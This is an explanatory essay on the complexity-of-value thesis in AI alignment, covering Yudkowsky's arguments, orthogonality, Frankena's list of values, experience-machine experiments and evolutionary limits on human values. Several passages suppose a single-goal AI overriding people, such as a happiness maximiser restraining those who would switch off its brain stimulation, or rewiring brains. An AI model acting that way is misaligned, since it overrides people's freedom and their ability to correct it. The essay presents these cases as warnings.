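# The complexity of human values and what a good future should preserve

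## The thesis and its origins

In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", robots guard people from every harm and take over all their work. People are safe and comfortable but have nothing left to decide or achieve. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, used the story to illustrate what happens when a powerful machine gives people everything they want except control over their own lives. He thought that leaving out even one value in this way could lead to a fate worse than death.

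The complexity of value thesis holds that human beings value many things for their own sake, that fully describing these things takes a large amount of information, and that no simple principle such as "maximise pleasure" captures them all. A related claim, the fragility of value, is that a small error or omission in the description can destroy most of the value of the resulting future. Philosophers have argued since ancient Greece about whether there is one basic good or several. Yudkowsky raised the question in the context of engineering, where the answer matters because a sufficiently powerful machine might shape the future around whatever goal its builders gave it.

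### Ends, means and utility functions

The thesis is about terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, as opposed to instrumental values, which they want because they lead to something else. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, gives the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin, but only because he expects it to cure her. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it from her.

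A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In Yudkowsky's example the sister's survival scores 1 and her death 0. She has a 0.9 chance of surviving with the drug and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of each outcome's utility times its probability given the action:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

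Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, so the agent gives it. U has no term for penicillin itself. The drug's instrumental value comes entirely from the probabilities, so it changes when the agent's beliefs about medicine change. U can have any number of terms, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer a short one.

Real people do not have such a function. In the wiki entry *Terminal Value* (last updated in 2014), JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek caution that the concept does not usefully apply to all AIs and that nobody knows how well it applies to living things. Yudkowsky grants that people do not know their own values and can discover them only through error-prone reflection. "Humans have many terminal values" is therefore best read as a claim that an idealised description of what people want would still have many entries after everything wanted merely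 as a means was removed.

### Intelligence without human goals

An optimiser searches for the outcomes that score highest on some objective. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined powerful agent whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. A common first reaction is that anything clever enough to remake the world would realise that paperclips are a stupid thing to want.

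The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He allowed for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

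Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His thesis could therefore hold even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being who understood them, because an agent could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them. Someone can deny that such an agent is "rational" without disagreeing with Bostrom. The thesis is also only about what is possible. He did not claim that every goal is equally easy to build into a machine, and he thought a machine that counts grains of sand would be easier to make than one with human-like values.

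Orthogonality alone does not make it hard to build a machine with good goals. If goodness were about as easy to specify as "make paperclips", programmers could simply write it down. In *Complexity of value*, an article for the AI alignment reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky presents complexity as the next step in the argument: good behaviour does not follow automatically from intelligence, and it takes a great deal of work to specify.

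### Complexity as length of description

"Complex" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A program of a few lines can print a million digits of pi, even though the digits look patternless. A million rolls of a fair ten-sided die amount to about 3.3 million bits, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can print them, because no rule generates them. According to the thesis, human values contain a lot of information that, like the die rolls, no short rule generates.

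Yudkowsky contrasts human values with reasoning about facts. Evolution selected humans for working out where the fruit trees are and which snakes are poisonous, and their descendants worked out general relativity. He thinks this was possible because good reasoning about facts has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. A mind that learns this core on one set of problems can apply it to others. If values have no such core, a machine that behaves well on several kinds of moral problem may still behave badly on a new kind.

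However, Kolmogorov complexity is not quite the right measure if taken literally, because a very short program might produce human values by simulating evolutionary histories until a species close enough to humanity appeared. Yudkowsky considers this possibility and sets it aside, because the program would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. His thesis concerns descriptions that developers could use in practice and acceptably.

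### Frankena's list

The usual first piece of evidence is a list of things that people have held to be good in themselves, which the American philosopher William Frankena published in his 1973 book *Ethics*. It includes life, health and strength, consciousness and activity, pleasure, happiness and contentment, truth, understanding and wisdom, and beauty and the experience of beauty. It also includes moral virtue, a just distribution of goods and evils, love, friendship and cooperation, power and achievement, self-expression, freedom, harmony in one's life, peace and security, adventure and novelty, and the esteem of others.

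The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes Frankena's list as one of the most comprehensive, and says almost any philosopher who has addressed what has intrinsic value will find their answer on it. Frankena thought that communion with God, which some believers regard as the highest good, fell under knowledge and love. The list conspicuously omits wild nature, though a growning number of people hold that untouched landscapes or animal species have value in themselves.

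Yudkowsky uses the list to support two points. First, the entries do not seem to be means to one another. A system with little power that cared only about happiness might well give people more freedom, since freedom tends to make them happier. If it had a lot of power, it would find more direct ways to produce happiness and would no longer provide freedom. Second, many of the words have no short definition that separates the valuable thing from a worthless imitation.

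The list is only suggestive evidence. It collects what different people have proposed, so its length partly reflects their disagreements. A hedonist, for example, would keep pleasure and cross out most of the rest. The list is also only a few dozen words long, so if human values contain a great deal of information, most of it must lie in what words like "friendship" mean. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can settle the matter for certain without first determining what moral claims are about.

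### Three factual claims and a normative one

The Arbital article breaks the thesis into parts. The most basic is that what people value consists of many independent facts. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The phrase alone would fit a universe full of tiny learning programs, all receiving high reward. If the explanation excludes those, it still fits a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. If it excludes that too, it still fits a person living in a convincing simulation among imaginary friends. Each correction adds something that the earlier ones did not imply.

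Incompressibility is the claim that no simple principle reproduces all these facts. Yudkowsky adds that no simple instruction would happen to bring about good outcomes either. His general argument is that there are far more long strings of data than short programs, so most long strings have no short program that prints them. He says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes compress to 990 bytes. The true share is far smaller, below 1 in 10²³, because the ten bytes saved are 80 bits. But this count applies to strings picked at random. Like the digits of pi, human values are not random, since they came out of evolution and culture. The counting argument therefore gives at most a presumption against simple principles, and the thesis has to be tested mainly by examining particular proposals.

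Fragility concerns what happens when a description of human values is slightly wrong. Yudkowsky imagines an exact specification of 1,000 bytes and a machine that has only 950 of them. The machine might achieve none of the value, rather than the 95% one would naively expect. *Complexity of value*, on the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not reach someone 90% similar to your friend. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal, not that all of them would be.

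Someone can hold one of these claims without the others. A phone number of ten random digits is fragile and incompressible, but it holds only about 33 bits, so it is not very complex. A photograph holds millions of bits, and the face in it remains recognisable after many of them are lost. If human values resemble photographs, they are complex without being fragile. Complexity and incompressibility are harder to separate, because anything that truly needs a long description has no exact short one. They can be separated if approximate descriptions count, since someone can accept that values contain endless detail and still believe that a simple rule captures most of what matters.

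The claim that a good future should preserve the many things people value is normative and does not follow from these factual claims alone, but *Value is Fragile* presents them together. Its central statement is that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals, and worth here means worth as humans judge it. Yudkowsky argues that any change for the better needs a criterion of "better", and that the only one people have is in their own brains. He does not want the future to resemble the present, and would welcome a civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he could not understand at all, so long as it descended from human values in the right way.

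A reader could accept all the factual claims and reject the normative one. According to the LessWrong wiki, it is coherent to think that only some human values matter morally and that those form a small, manageable set. For example, a hedonist might agree that people want honour and adventure for their own sake but think only their pleasure matters morally. Conversely, someone could believe that all human values come down to pleasure and still insist as firmly as Yudkowsky does that the future must preserve them.

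### Complex values and complex worlds

A system can produce complex results without having complex values. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, one starting pattern of five cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles. Victory at Go is easy to define, yet skilled players produce very subtle games in pursuit of it. A paperclip maximiser would presumably need mines, factories, spacecraft and a lot of science. So the complexity of a future is not evidence that it contains friendship or beauty.

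Kolmogorov complexity makes the relation more exact. Suppose an agent with utility function U chooses the best outcome from a finite set S. A program could run through S, score every outcome and return the winner, which gives

K(best outcome) ≤ K(S) + K(U) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant. If the goal and the set of options both have short descriptions, so does the winning outcome, however elaborate it looks. (For the real world K(S) may be large, since it has to take in the starting conditions.) What looks elaborate is the product of a long computation from a short description. Computer scientists have a separate measure for this, logical depth, which is the amount of computation it takes to produce a pattern.

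It is also a mistake to think that complexity is what makes things valuable. In *Measuring Complexity* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo gave the counterexample of a hot gas, which takes a vast number of bits to describe exactly, yet anyone can make another just like it. A machine that maximised Kolmogorov complexity would do best by filling the world with random noise. Logical depth looks more promising because it distinguishes the gas from the DNA of a California condor, which is the product of millions of years of selection. But Szabo pointed out that depth measures the work needed to produce a thing, and that equating this with the thing's worth repeats the error of Marx's labour theory of value.

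Yudkowsky had met people who wanted to give a superintelligence "complexity" as its goal. They told him that it would notice how complex the bond between parent and child is, and so would encourage mothers to love their children. He replied that a system really searching for complexity would go on to look for something more complex than that bond. He also thought their argument showed that parental love was what they valued, since they recommended complexity as a way to protect it.

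### How the idea developed

The thesis took shape in essays that Yudkowsky wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias* between 2007 and 2009. He wrote *Fake Utility Functions* in December 2007 in response to people who kept proposing one simple goal as all that a superintelligence would need. He suspected that his earlier use of the term "supergoal" for an AI's objective had encouraged some of them to look for a single goal above all others. *Value is Fragile* followed in January 2009. Yudkowsky wrote that its central statement relied on more of his earlier posts than any other statement he could pick, about three quarters of them. He did not try to set out the whole argument in the essay, so it is best read as a conclusion drawn from those posts.

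During the same period Yudkowsky wrote a series on what he called Fun Theory, which asks what a good future would be like to live in. The LessWrong wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* classes the series as part of the complexity of value thesis and lists among its questions whether the universe could ever run out of fun. The series includes essays on boredom, sympathy and romantic attachment. According to the wiki's *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky was responding to critics such as George Orwell, who had complained that authors never imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. Yudkowsky worried that people would not work towards a future they could not imagine enjoying.

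Yudkowsky (2011) presented an academic version of the thesis in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, a six-page paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence. "Friendly AI" was his name for the problem of ensuring that a self-improving and eventually superintelligent system leads to a good outcome. He argued that the problem is solvable but not in any simple way, and that designers should have the system learn human values in detail as a basis for further reflection. The paper cites Frankena's book and Yudkowsky's earlier dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard over machines that learn from smiling faces.

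Yudkowsky's Arbital article, *Complexity of value*, came later; the copy on LessWrong shows a last edit in April 2016. The article splits the thesis into parts and argues more cautiously than the 2009 essay, claiming that there is "no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". "Meta" covers indirect methods, such as a system that learns values from human data or asks people when their instructions are ambiguous. The article thus leaves open that a machine could come to have good goals, and denies only that anyone can write those goals down directly in a short form.

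One commenter on Arbital found this version close to obvious. The commenter argued that the exact complexity of human values makes little practical difference, because hardly anyone is sure enough of what they want to commit to a fixed statement of it forever. Yudkowsky replied that it matters for modest tasks too. If there were a simple and robust way to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones, people could safely give a powerful system ordinary instructions and decide humanity's destiny later. Without one, he wrote, it is a problem even to get a system to paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars.

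## Whether human values reduce to one

Frankena's long list doesn't show that there are many basic values if people want every item on it for the sake of one thing, such as happiness. Value monists think there is only one basic value, and value pluralists think there are several. The best-known monists are hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain matter for their own sake. A hedonist can agree that people pursue friendship, knowledge and freedom, but explain all three as ways of getting pleasure.

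### The test by cheaper routes

Pluralists try to tell ends from means by imagining someone who gets the supposed end without the means. With happiness and freedom as the example, the argument runs as follows:

1. People seem to want several things for their own sake, including happiness and freedom.
2. A powerful optimiser for happiness alone would find ways of producing it that do away with freedom.
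3. If people wanted freedom only as a means to happiness, they would not mind losing it once they had all the happiness they could get.
4. They do mind.

It follows that people want freedom at least partly for its own sake.

Yudkowsky's example of freedom and happiness follows a general method he describes on Arbital. When someone claims that A is only a means to B, he recommends looking for some C that would lead to even more B. A system that cared only about B would choose C and drop A.

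Some made-up numbers illustrate this. Suppose a machine's only goal is human happiness, and it can either remove restrictions on people, which yields three units of happiness per unit of effort, or supply entertainment, which yields one. It will put all its effort into removing restrictions, and an observer might conclude that it values freedom. Now suppose it learns to stimulate the brain directly, which yields a thousand. Its goal hasn't changed, but it will stop putting any effort into freedom, and if free people would sometimes switch the stimulation off, it will have a reason to restrain them.

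*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes how a machine might pursue a single value by altering people's brains. Neuroscientists increasingly think of pleasure as a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations. A machine that maximised human pleasure in this sense could restructure people's brains so that one easily arranged experience, such as lying still on the ground, received as much gloss as possible. Other kinds of monism have similar problems. People's desires are inconsistent, and one person's often conflict with another's, so a machine built to satisfy them might do better by rewiring everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground.

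The test compares only two values at a time, so freedom and happiness could still both be means to some third thing. It also relies on people's reactions to imagined cases, and a hedonist can say that those who mind losing their freedom are confused or have not imagined the case properly. Philosophers have mostly debated this through a single thought experiment.

### Nozick's experience machine

The thought experiment comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Neuropsychologists have built a machine that can give people any experience they like. Someone who plugs in floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and feels as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. While inside, they think it is all really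 happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug in for life.

He thought they would not, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine confines them to a reality that other people have made, when many want contact with something deeper.

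Nozick then imagined further machines to fill these gaps. A transformation machine would turn people into any sort of person they wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that they would have produced. He found these machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. In effect, he was repeating the test, each time giving people one more thing they said they wanted and finding that something was still missing.

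In 1989 Nozick returned to the experience machine and added a case without any technology. Few parents would wish their child a life of great satisfaction that rested on deception, with friends who only pretended to admire the child's work and a partner who was secretly unfaithful. The deceived person is happy because he thinks he is loved, and he wants this to be true. Nozick called happiness precious and did not object to using the machine for a while, but he denied that happiness was the only thing that mattered.

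### Reversing the choice

For decades most philosophers thought the experience machine was a decisive objection to hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Dan Weijers listed 28 scholars who had written that it refutes hedonism or similar theories. But people who refuse to plug in might simply be reluctant to give up the life they have. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested testing this by asking people to imagine that they are already in the machine and can leave.

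Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, published an experiment of this kind in 2010. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling of his scenario, a man comes to the door, explains that the reader's whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether they would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave different versions to groups of 24 students. When the life outside was in a maximum security prison, 87% chose to stay plugged in. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% stayed. About half stayed when he did not describe the outside life, and 59% stayed when he added that it was nothing like the life they had known.

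De Brigard attributed these results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. On his account, people dislike abandoning the life they have been living, and it matters little whether that life is real. But his groups were small, and with 24 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The reversal also does not remove the bias, because the machine is now the status quo and the bias favours staying in it.

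In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to design a version of the thought experiment that favoured neither the machine nor reality. He first gave Nozick's original to 79 students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction. Another group of 77 read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 55% chose the machine.

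Support for the machine rose by about 40 points between Nozick's version and this one. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the rise into three parts. Removing irrelevant worries accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting Boris's past evenly between machine and reality for the other 12. Only the even split isolates the effect of status quo bias, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken that bias. The 12 points for the even split are uncertain, because when Weijers tested that change in 2011, support went from 45 of 93 students to 75 of 124, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In 2011 he had argued, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias is the best explanation of why people refuse. He later concluded only that his least biased scenario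 gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven instead replaced Nozick's machine with a pill. While 29% of participants accepted a short version of Nozick's offer, 53% accepted the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this changes the question, because someone who takes the pill feels much better but still perceives the real world and deals with real people. They give up having feelings that suit their situation. The experiment therefore suggests that many people who refuse the machine don't object to artificial pleasure as such.

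People may also refuse to plug in because of their attachments to others. In Weijers's 2018 study, 42% of 140 Americans recruited online said they would plug in. He told another 101 that their friends and family had all moved into their own machines and would be out of contact, and 68% of this group said they would plug in. In his slides *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) concludes that people matter more than reality in these choices. A hedonist could reply that reality without friends is also less pleasant, so the rise does not show whether people value their real friends or only pleasant company. The slides also report an objection by Basil Smith, who thinks that much of what looks like status quo bias is a rational wish to keep particular people and places. If he is right, the apparent bias partly reflects something else that people value.

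Most professional philosophers say they would not enter the experience machine. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Of the 1,642 who answered this question, 77% said no, 13% said yes, and 10% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because philosophers may be no better than others at following the rules of the thought experiment. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored or added to its terms, compared with 39% of laypeople. One respondent, for example, could not ignore "my husband and son".

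### What status quo bias leaves unexplained

A preference for the status quo cannot explain why about half of De Brigard's students would have left the only life they knew for one they had heard nothing about. Nobody had promised them more pleasure, so something else must have attracted them, perhaps reality or curiosity. The bias also cannot explain why far more people stayed when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco, since the status quo was the same in both cases. That difference shows that pleasure matters a great deal, which is compatible with pluralism.

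For Boris, 45% chose reality even though the machine would be much more enjoyable. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the other 55% are not necessarily hedonists, because they may think reality is good for Boris but pleasure is worth more. To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people then chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

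Critics object that Rowland did not let people answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. This objection has little force, because only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most explained that reality matters in itself. Their more serious objection is that choosing reality required no sacrifice, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism had a reason to choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much. Measuring how much requires a case in which Boris has to give something up, and then the answers divide almost evenly.

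Together, the experiments undermine the claim that nearly everyone puts reality far above pleasure. But pluralism requires only the weaker claim that many people, after allowing for bias, would give up some pleasure for something else.

What people value may also differ from what is valuable. Most people could care about reality and be mistaken to do so. Opponents of hedonism therefore usually argue that the best explanation of why so many people care about reality is that it is good for them. This argument matters for the normative part of the complexity of value thesis, but the factual parts do not need it.

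### Hedonist replies

Some hedonists accept that people reject the experience machine and try to explain this away. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, so that even the wish to stay in reality comes from it. But people who refuse the machine knowingly choose less pleasure, so Silverstein has to appeal to an unconscious desire for pleasure, for which there is little evidence. Even if he were right about where our desires come from, they may now aim at other things. A person who learned to love freedom because it was pleasant might still object to a machine that offered only the pleasure.

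In 2006 Roger Crisp, a prominent hedonist, posed the challenge to his own view by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, acts bravely and loves others. The other is spent in an experience machine that simulates all of this. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the person who lives them, but most people think the real one is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer replied in 2014 that moral judgements distort this reaction. They argued that the real novelist and scientist contributes to the world, and that people confuse a morally better life with one that is better for the person living it.

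This is a good defence of hedonism as a theory of well-being, which concerns only what makes a life good for the person living it. It does not support the claim that all human values reduce to pleasure. If people prefer the real life because it helps others, they care about helping others as well as how life feels.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, restates the argument that people refuse Nozick's experience machine out of bias, and adds that they may also refuse because they dislike risk. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But its users know the world is simulated and meet other real people there, so they keep much of what Nozick thought the machine would take away.

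The British philosopher David Pearce's basic claim about value is that without the experience of pleasure and pain, "nothing inherently matters". He wants to abolish suffering, and thinks that social reform alone cannot do so because of the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to return to their usual mood after good or bad events. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he considers brain stimulation, drugs and genetic changes that would raise this usual level. He favours genetics, and expects parents to be able to choose embryos with a disposition to be happy and empathetic.

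That claim is weaker than hedonism. A pluralist could agree that nothing would matter in a universe without feeling and still hold that in a universe with feeling, friendship and truth matter too. Pearce's genetic programme does not require monism either. People with a higher usual mood could go on writing novels and loving real people, and would enjoy both more. Hedonism and pluralism conflict here only at the extreme. Pearce asks whether a benevolent superintelligence with a utilitarian ethic might turn humans into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A consistent hedonist would have no objection in principle, while a pluralist would see it as the loss of nearly everything else that matters.

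Few people seem to want anything like that future. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Kimberly Inglis described a world in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure, with no virtual reality. Only 5.3% of participants thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Some of the others may have imagined the bliss as boring or disgusting, though it wouldn't be to those feeling it. They may also have been making a moral judgement about everyone, but that is less of a problem here because the question is what everyone's future should be like.

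### Beauty as compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has proposed a simple principle that covers curiosity and beauty. He imagines an observer that stores everything it perceives in as few bits as possible. A pattern is beautiful to this observer if it takes few bits to store, given what the observer already knows. It is interesting if the observer is still learning to store it in fewer. The reward for curiosity is the number of bits saved:

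reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

A dark room is boring because the observer can already compress it completely, and random noise is boring because nobody can learn to compress it. Science and music fall in between because the observer can still learn to compress them better. This single formula explains quite a lot, including why a favourite song eventually becomes dull.

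Yudkowsky mentions the proposal on Arbital as a cautionary example of trying to reduce all human value to one principle, but he does not argue against it there. One argument against it is that there are easier ways to save bits than doing physics or making music. A powerful system whose only goal was to save bits could generate long strings that look random but come from a short key. It could store each string in full, then look at the key and compress the string to almost nothing. Repeating this would earn far more reward than physics or music, so the system would have no further use for either. Schmidhuber may still be right about why people find things interesting, but if they would be sorry to see this game replace science, they value more in science than compression. The formula also does not account for justice or friendship.

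### Whether reflection might end in a simple value

The arguments so far concern what people value now. In *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, asked whether those are the right values to consider. People have many urges they would rather not have, so their actual values may be the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the point at which someone's principles and particular judgements agree and further thought changes neither. Evolution gave people many motives, but reflection might discard most of them and leave something simple. If so, someone might discover that simple value within a few decades and write it directly into a machine.

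One commenter asked whether anyone would really discard boredom, or sympathy for other people, after enough thought. The reply was that this seemed at least plausible, because people often wish they were less easily bored, and a dislike of futures that lack challenge might come down to wanting to look like someone who enjoys challenges. On this view, people start with intuitions and need reasons to adopt any of them as values, but don't need reasons to discard them.

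Another commenter made a version of the counting argument against simple principles. The commenter argued that the human brain is full of accidental detail, and that expecting all of it to add up to a simple goal would be like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. The reply was that much of this detail may be irrelevant to what people value. For example, a person with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random without valuing it, and some people become addicted to gambling more easily than others. The amount of detail in the brain therefore does not settle which values would survive reflection.

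Another reply was that many values give people a reason to resist losing them. Someone who loves their family will not willingly adopt a way of thinking that would make them stop. But people can have the same kind of reason to keep a belief, and that does not make it true. The reply also suggests that the values people reach through reflection depend on the views they start with. Someone who distrusts simple theories will guard against being talked into one, while someone who likes them will not, and both may reach a stable view. Dai found this plausible and concluded that some people may have simple values after reflection even if most do not.

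The most practical objection was that the supposedly simple theories are not simple. Utilitarians need to say which physical systems feel pleasure, how to measure it, and how to compare infinitely large worlds. One commenter said that utilitarians had made little progress on these questions in sixty years, and that changing the answer to even one could lead to a very different future. Dai answered that they had little reason to be so precise until recently. Someone building a machine today does not know the simple value, if there is one. The builder can give the machine only a complicated mixture of guesses, and the machine would need some way to improve on them.

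### Comparing and weighing values

Pluralism leaves open how much each value is worth. Nozick thought that most people would accept a little less total happiness for a life that gets better instead of worse, but might choose differently if the declining life had vastly more happiness. This suggests that people trade values against one another, but it doesn't show how much of one they would generally give up for another. Nozick doubted that anyone could say what percentage of life's value is happiness.

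How values combine matters as much as their weights. Suppose a utility function simply adds happiness H and freedom F:

U = aH + bF

If a utility function adds happiness and freedom, and a given amount of resources always produces the same amount of whichever one it is used for, an optimiser will put everything into the one that yields more utility per unit of resources. The resulting world will lack the other, even though the function includes it. If the function multiplies them instead, a world with no freedom scores zero however happy it is, so the optimiser has to provide both. People who say they value happiness and freedom have not specified whether the two should be added or multiplied.

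Even if people want many different things, we can still ask whether all of them, including the power on Frankena's list, deserve moral weight. Pearce thinks that competition for dominance among human males is the greatest underlying source of war and catastrophic risk, and he would like future people to be friendlier by nature. A pluralist can agree with him without accepting that pleasure is the only good, but then needs a way to decide which human values to keep.

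## How much information human values contain

Human values are complex only if it takes a great deal of information to define the basic values. Pluralism alone is not enough, since a list of basic values can be as short as Frankena's. One way to estimate how much information the definitions require is to look at where human values came from.

### One criterion, many drives

Natural selection has a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness. It measures how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives, with closer relatives counting more. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection did not produce people who want only to spread their genes.

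Such people are possible in principle. They would eat because they knew that food helps them reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful. They would have no interest in sex with birth control. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren until they used more of the family's resources than they contributed, and would then kill themselves. None of them would need hunger or curiosity as separate drives, because they could work out that starving or ignorant people leave fewer descendants.

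Yudkowsky's explanation is that learning from rewards evolved millions of years before reasoning about distant consequences. An animal cannot foresee that the sugar it eats in autumn will become fat that keeps it alive to mate in spring. But its genes can build a brain that finds apples delicious, so it only has to learn how to get them. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things that already felt good. Rebuilding the brain around reproduction would have required many simultaneous changes, which natural selection cannot make. Reproduction would also have been a useless goal for people who did not know what causes reproductive success, much of which biologists have worked out only in the last century.

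Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a formal version of this idea, due to Singh and colleagues. An agent with reward function r lives in some environment and produces a life history h, which has fitness F(h). The best reward function, from the standpoint of selection, is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into. The agent cannot observe F, so it learns from r, and r can reward things that are only loosely connected with fitness. Marinier and Laird found that a simulated agent with simple emotions learned faster than one that got a reward only when it reached its goal, because the emotions gave it frequent feedback along the way. This was a toy environment, but it illustrates why many intermediate rewards might serve a single criterion better than one final reward.

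People now pursue these rewards even when doing so doesn't help them reproduce, as when they use contraception, eat chocolate or listen to recordings of Bach. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* includes a thought experiment in which readers can agree to die so that something can use their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Someone whose only terminal value was genetic fitness would eagerly accept.

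The evolutionary account gives a good reason to expect several separate drives, but the number can't be inferred from it, and Yudkowsky's "thousand shards of desire" is a figure of speech. Fitness is a simple criterion, but that doesn't make human values simple, since the same criterion also produced foxes, rabbits and fruit flies. To get from fitness to a love of music, one would also need to know a lot about the environments and accidents that shaped human ancestors.

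### What the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

The human genome's 775 megabytes are an upper limit on how much information about values people can inherit genetically. The real amount must be far smaller, because the genome also contains the instructions for building the liver, the skeleton and the immune system.

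Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, guessed that describing the part that matters here, the brain's innate reward system, would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). He made this guess in a comment on *The heritability of human values* (2022), an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. At 50 characters a line, 5,000 lines would come to 250 kilobytes, or about one part in 3,000 of the genome.

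The limit only counts possible DNA sequences, so it holds even though DNA is not really a computer program. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes DNA as neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. However cells use their DNA, differences in DNA alone cannot produce more outcomes than there are possible sequences. The limit leaves out whatever the egg cell and its surroundings contribute.

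It also leaves out experience. One participant in the discussion of Miller's essay argued that most of the brain must be learned, because the genome is so small. Another replied that this does not follow. A small program can produce any amount of data, as with the digits of pi, so long as the data's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's length. Adult values could therefore be very detailed and still contain less information than the genome. They can contain more only if the rest comes from outside:

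K(adult values) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + c

Here c covers the fixed rules by which brains develop and learn.

There is reason to think the experience term matters. Miller credits Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, with observing that genes need not encode anything a child is sure to encounter. For example, genes can leave out much of what the brain needs to know about space and causality, because every child grows up among solid objects. Similarly, genes may not need to describe friendship in detail if every child grows up among other people.

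### Rewards plus learning

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which holds that adult values come mostly from learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such rewards, the person has a "shard", an influence on their decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends. On this view, people inherit a crude reward system, and their values are the many shards that develop from it.

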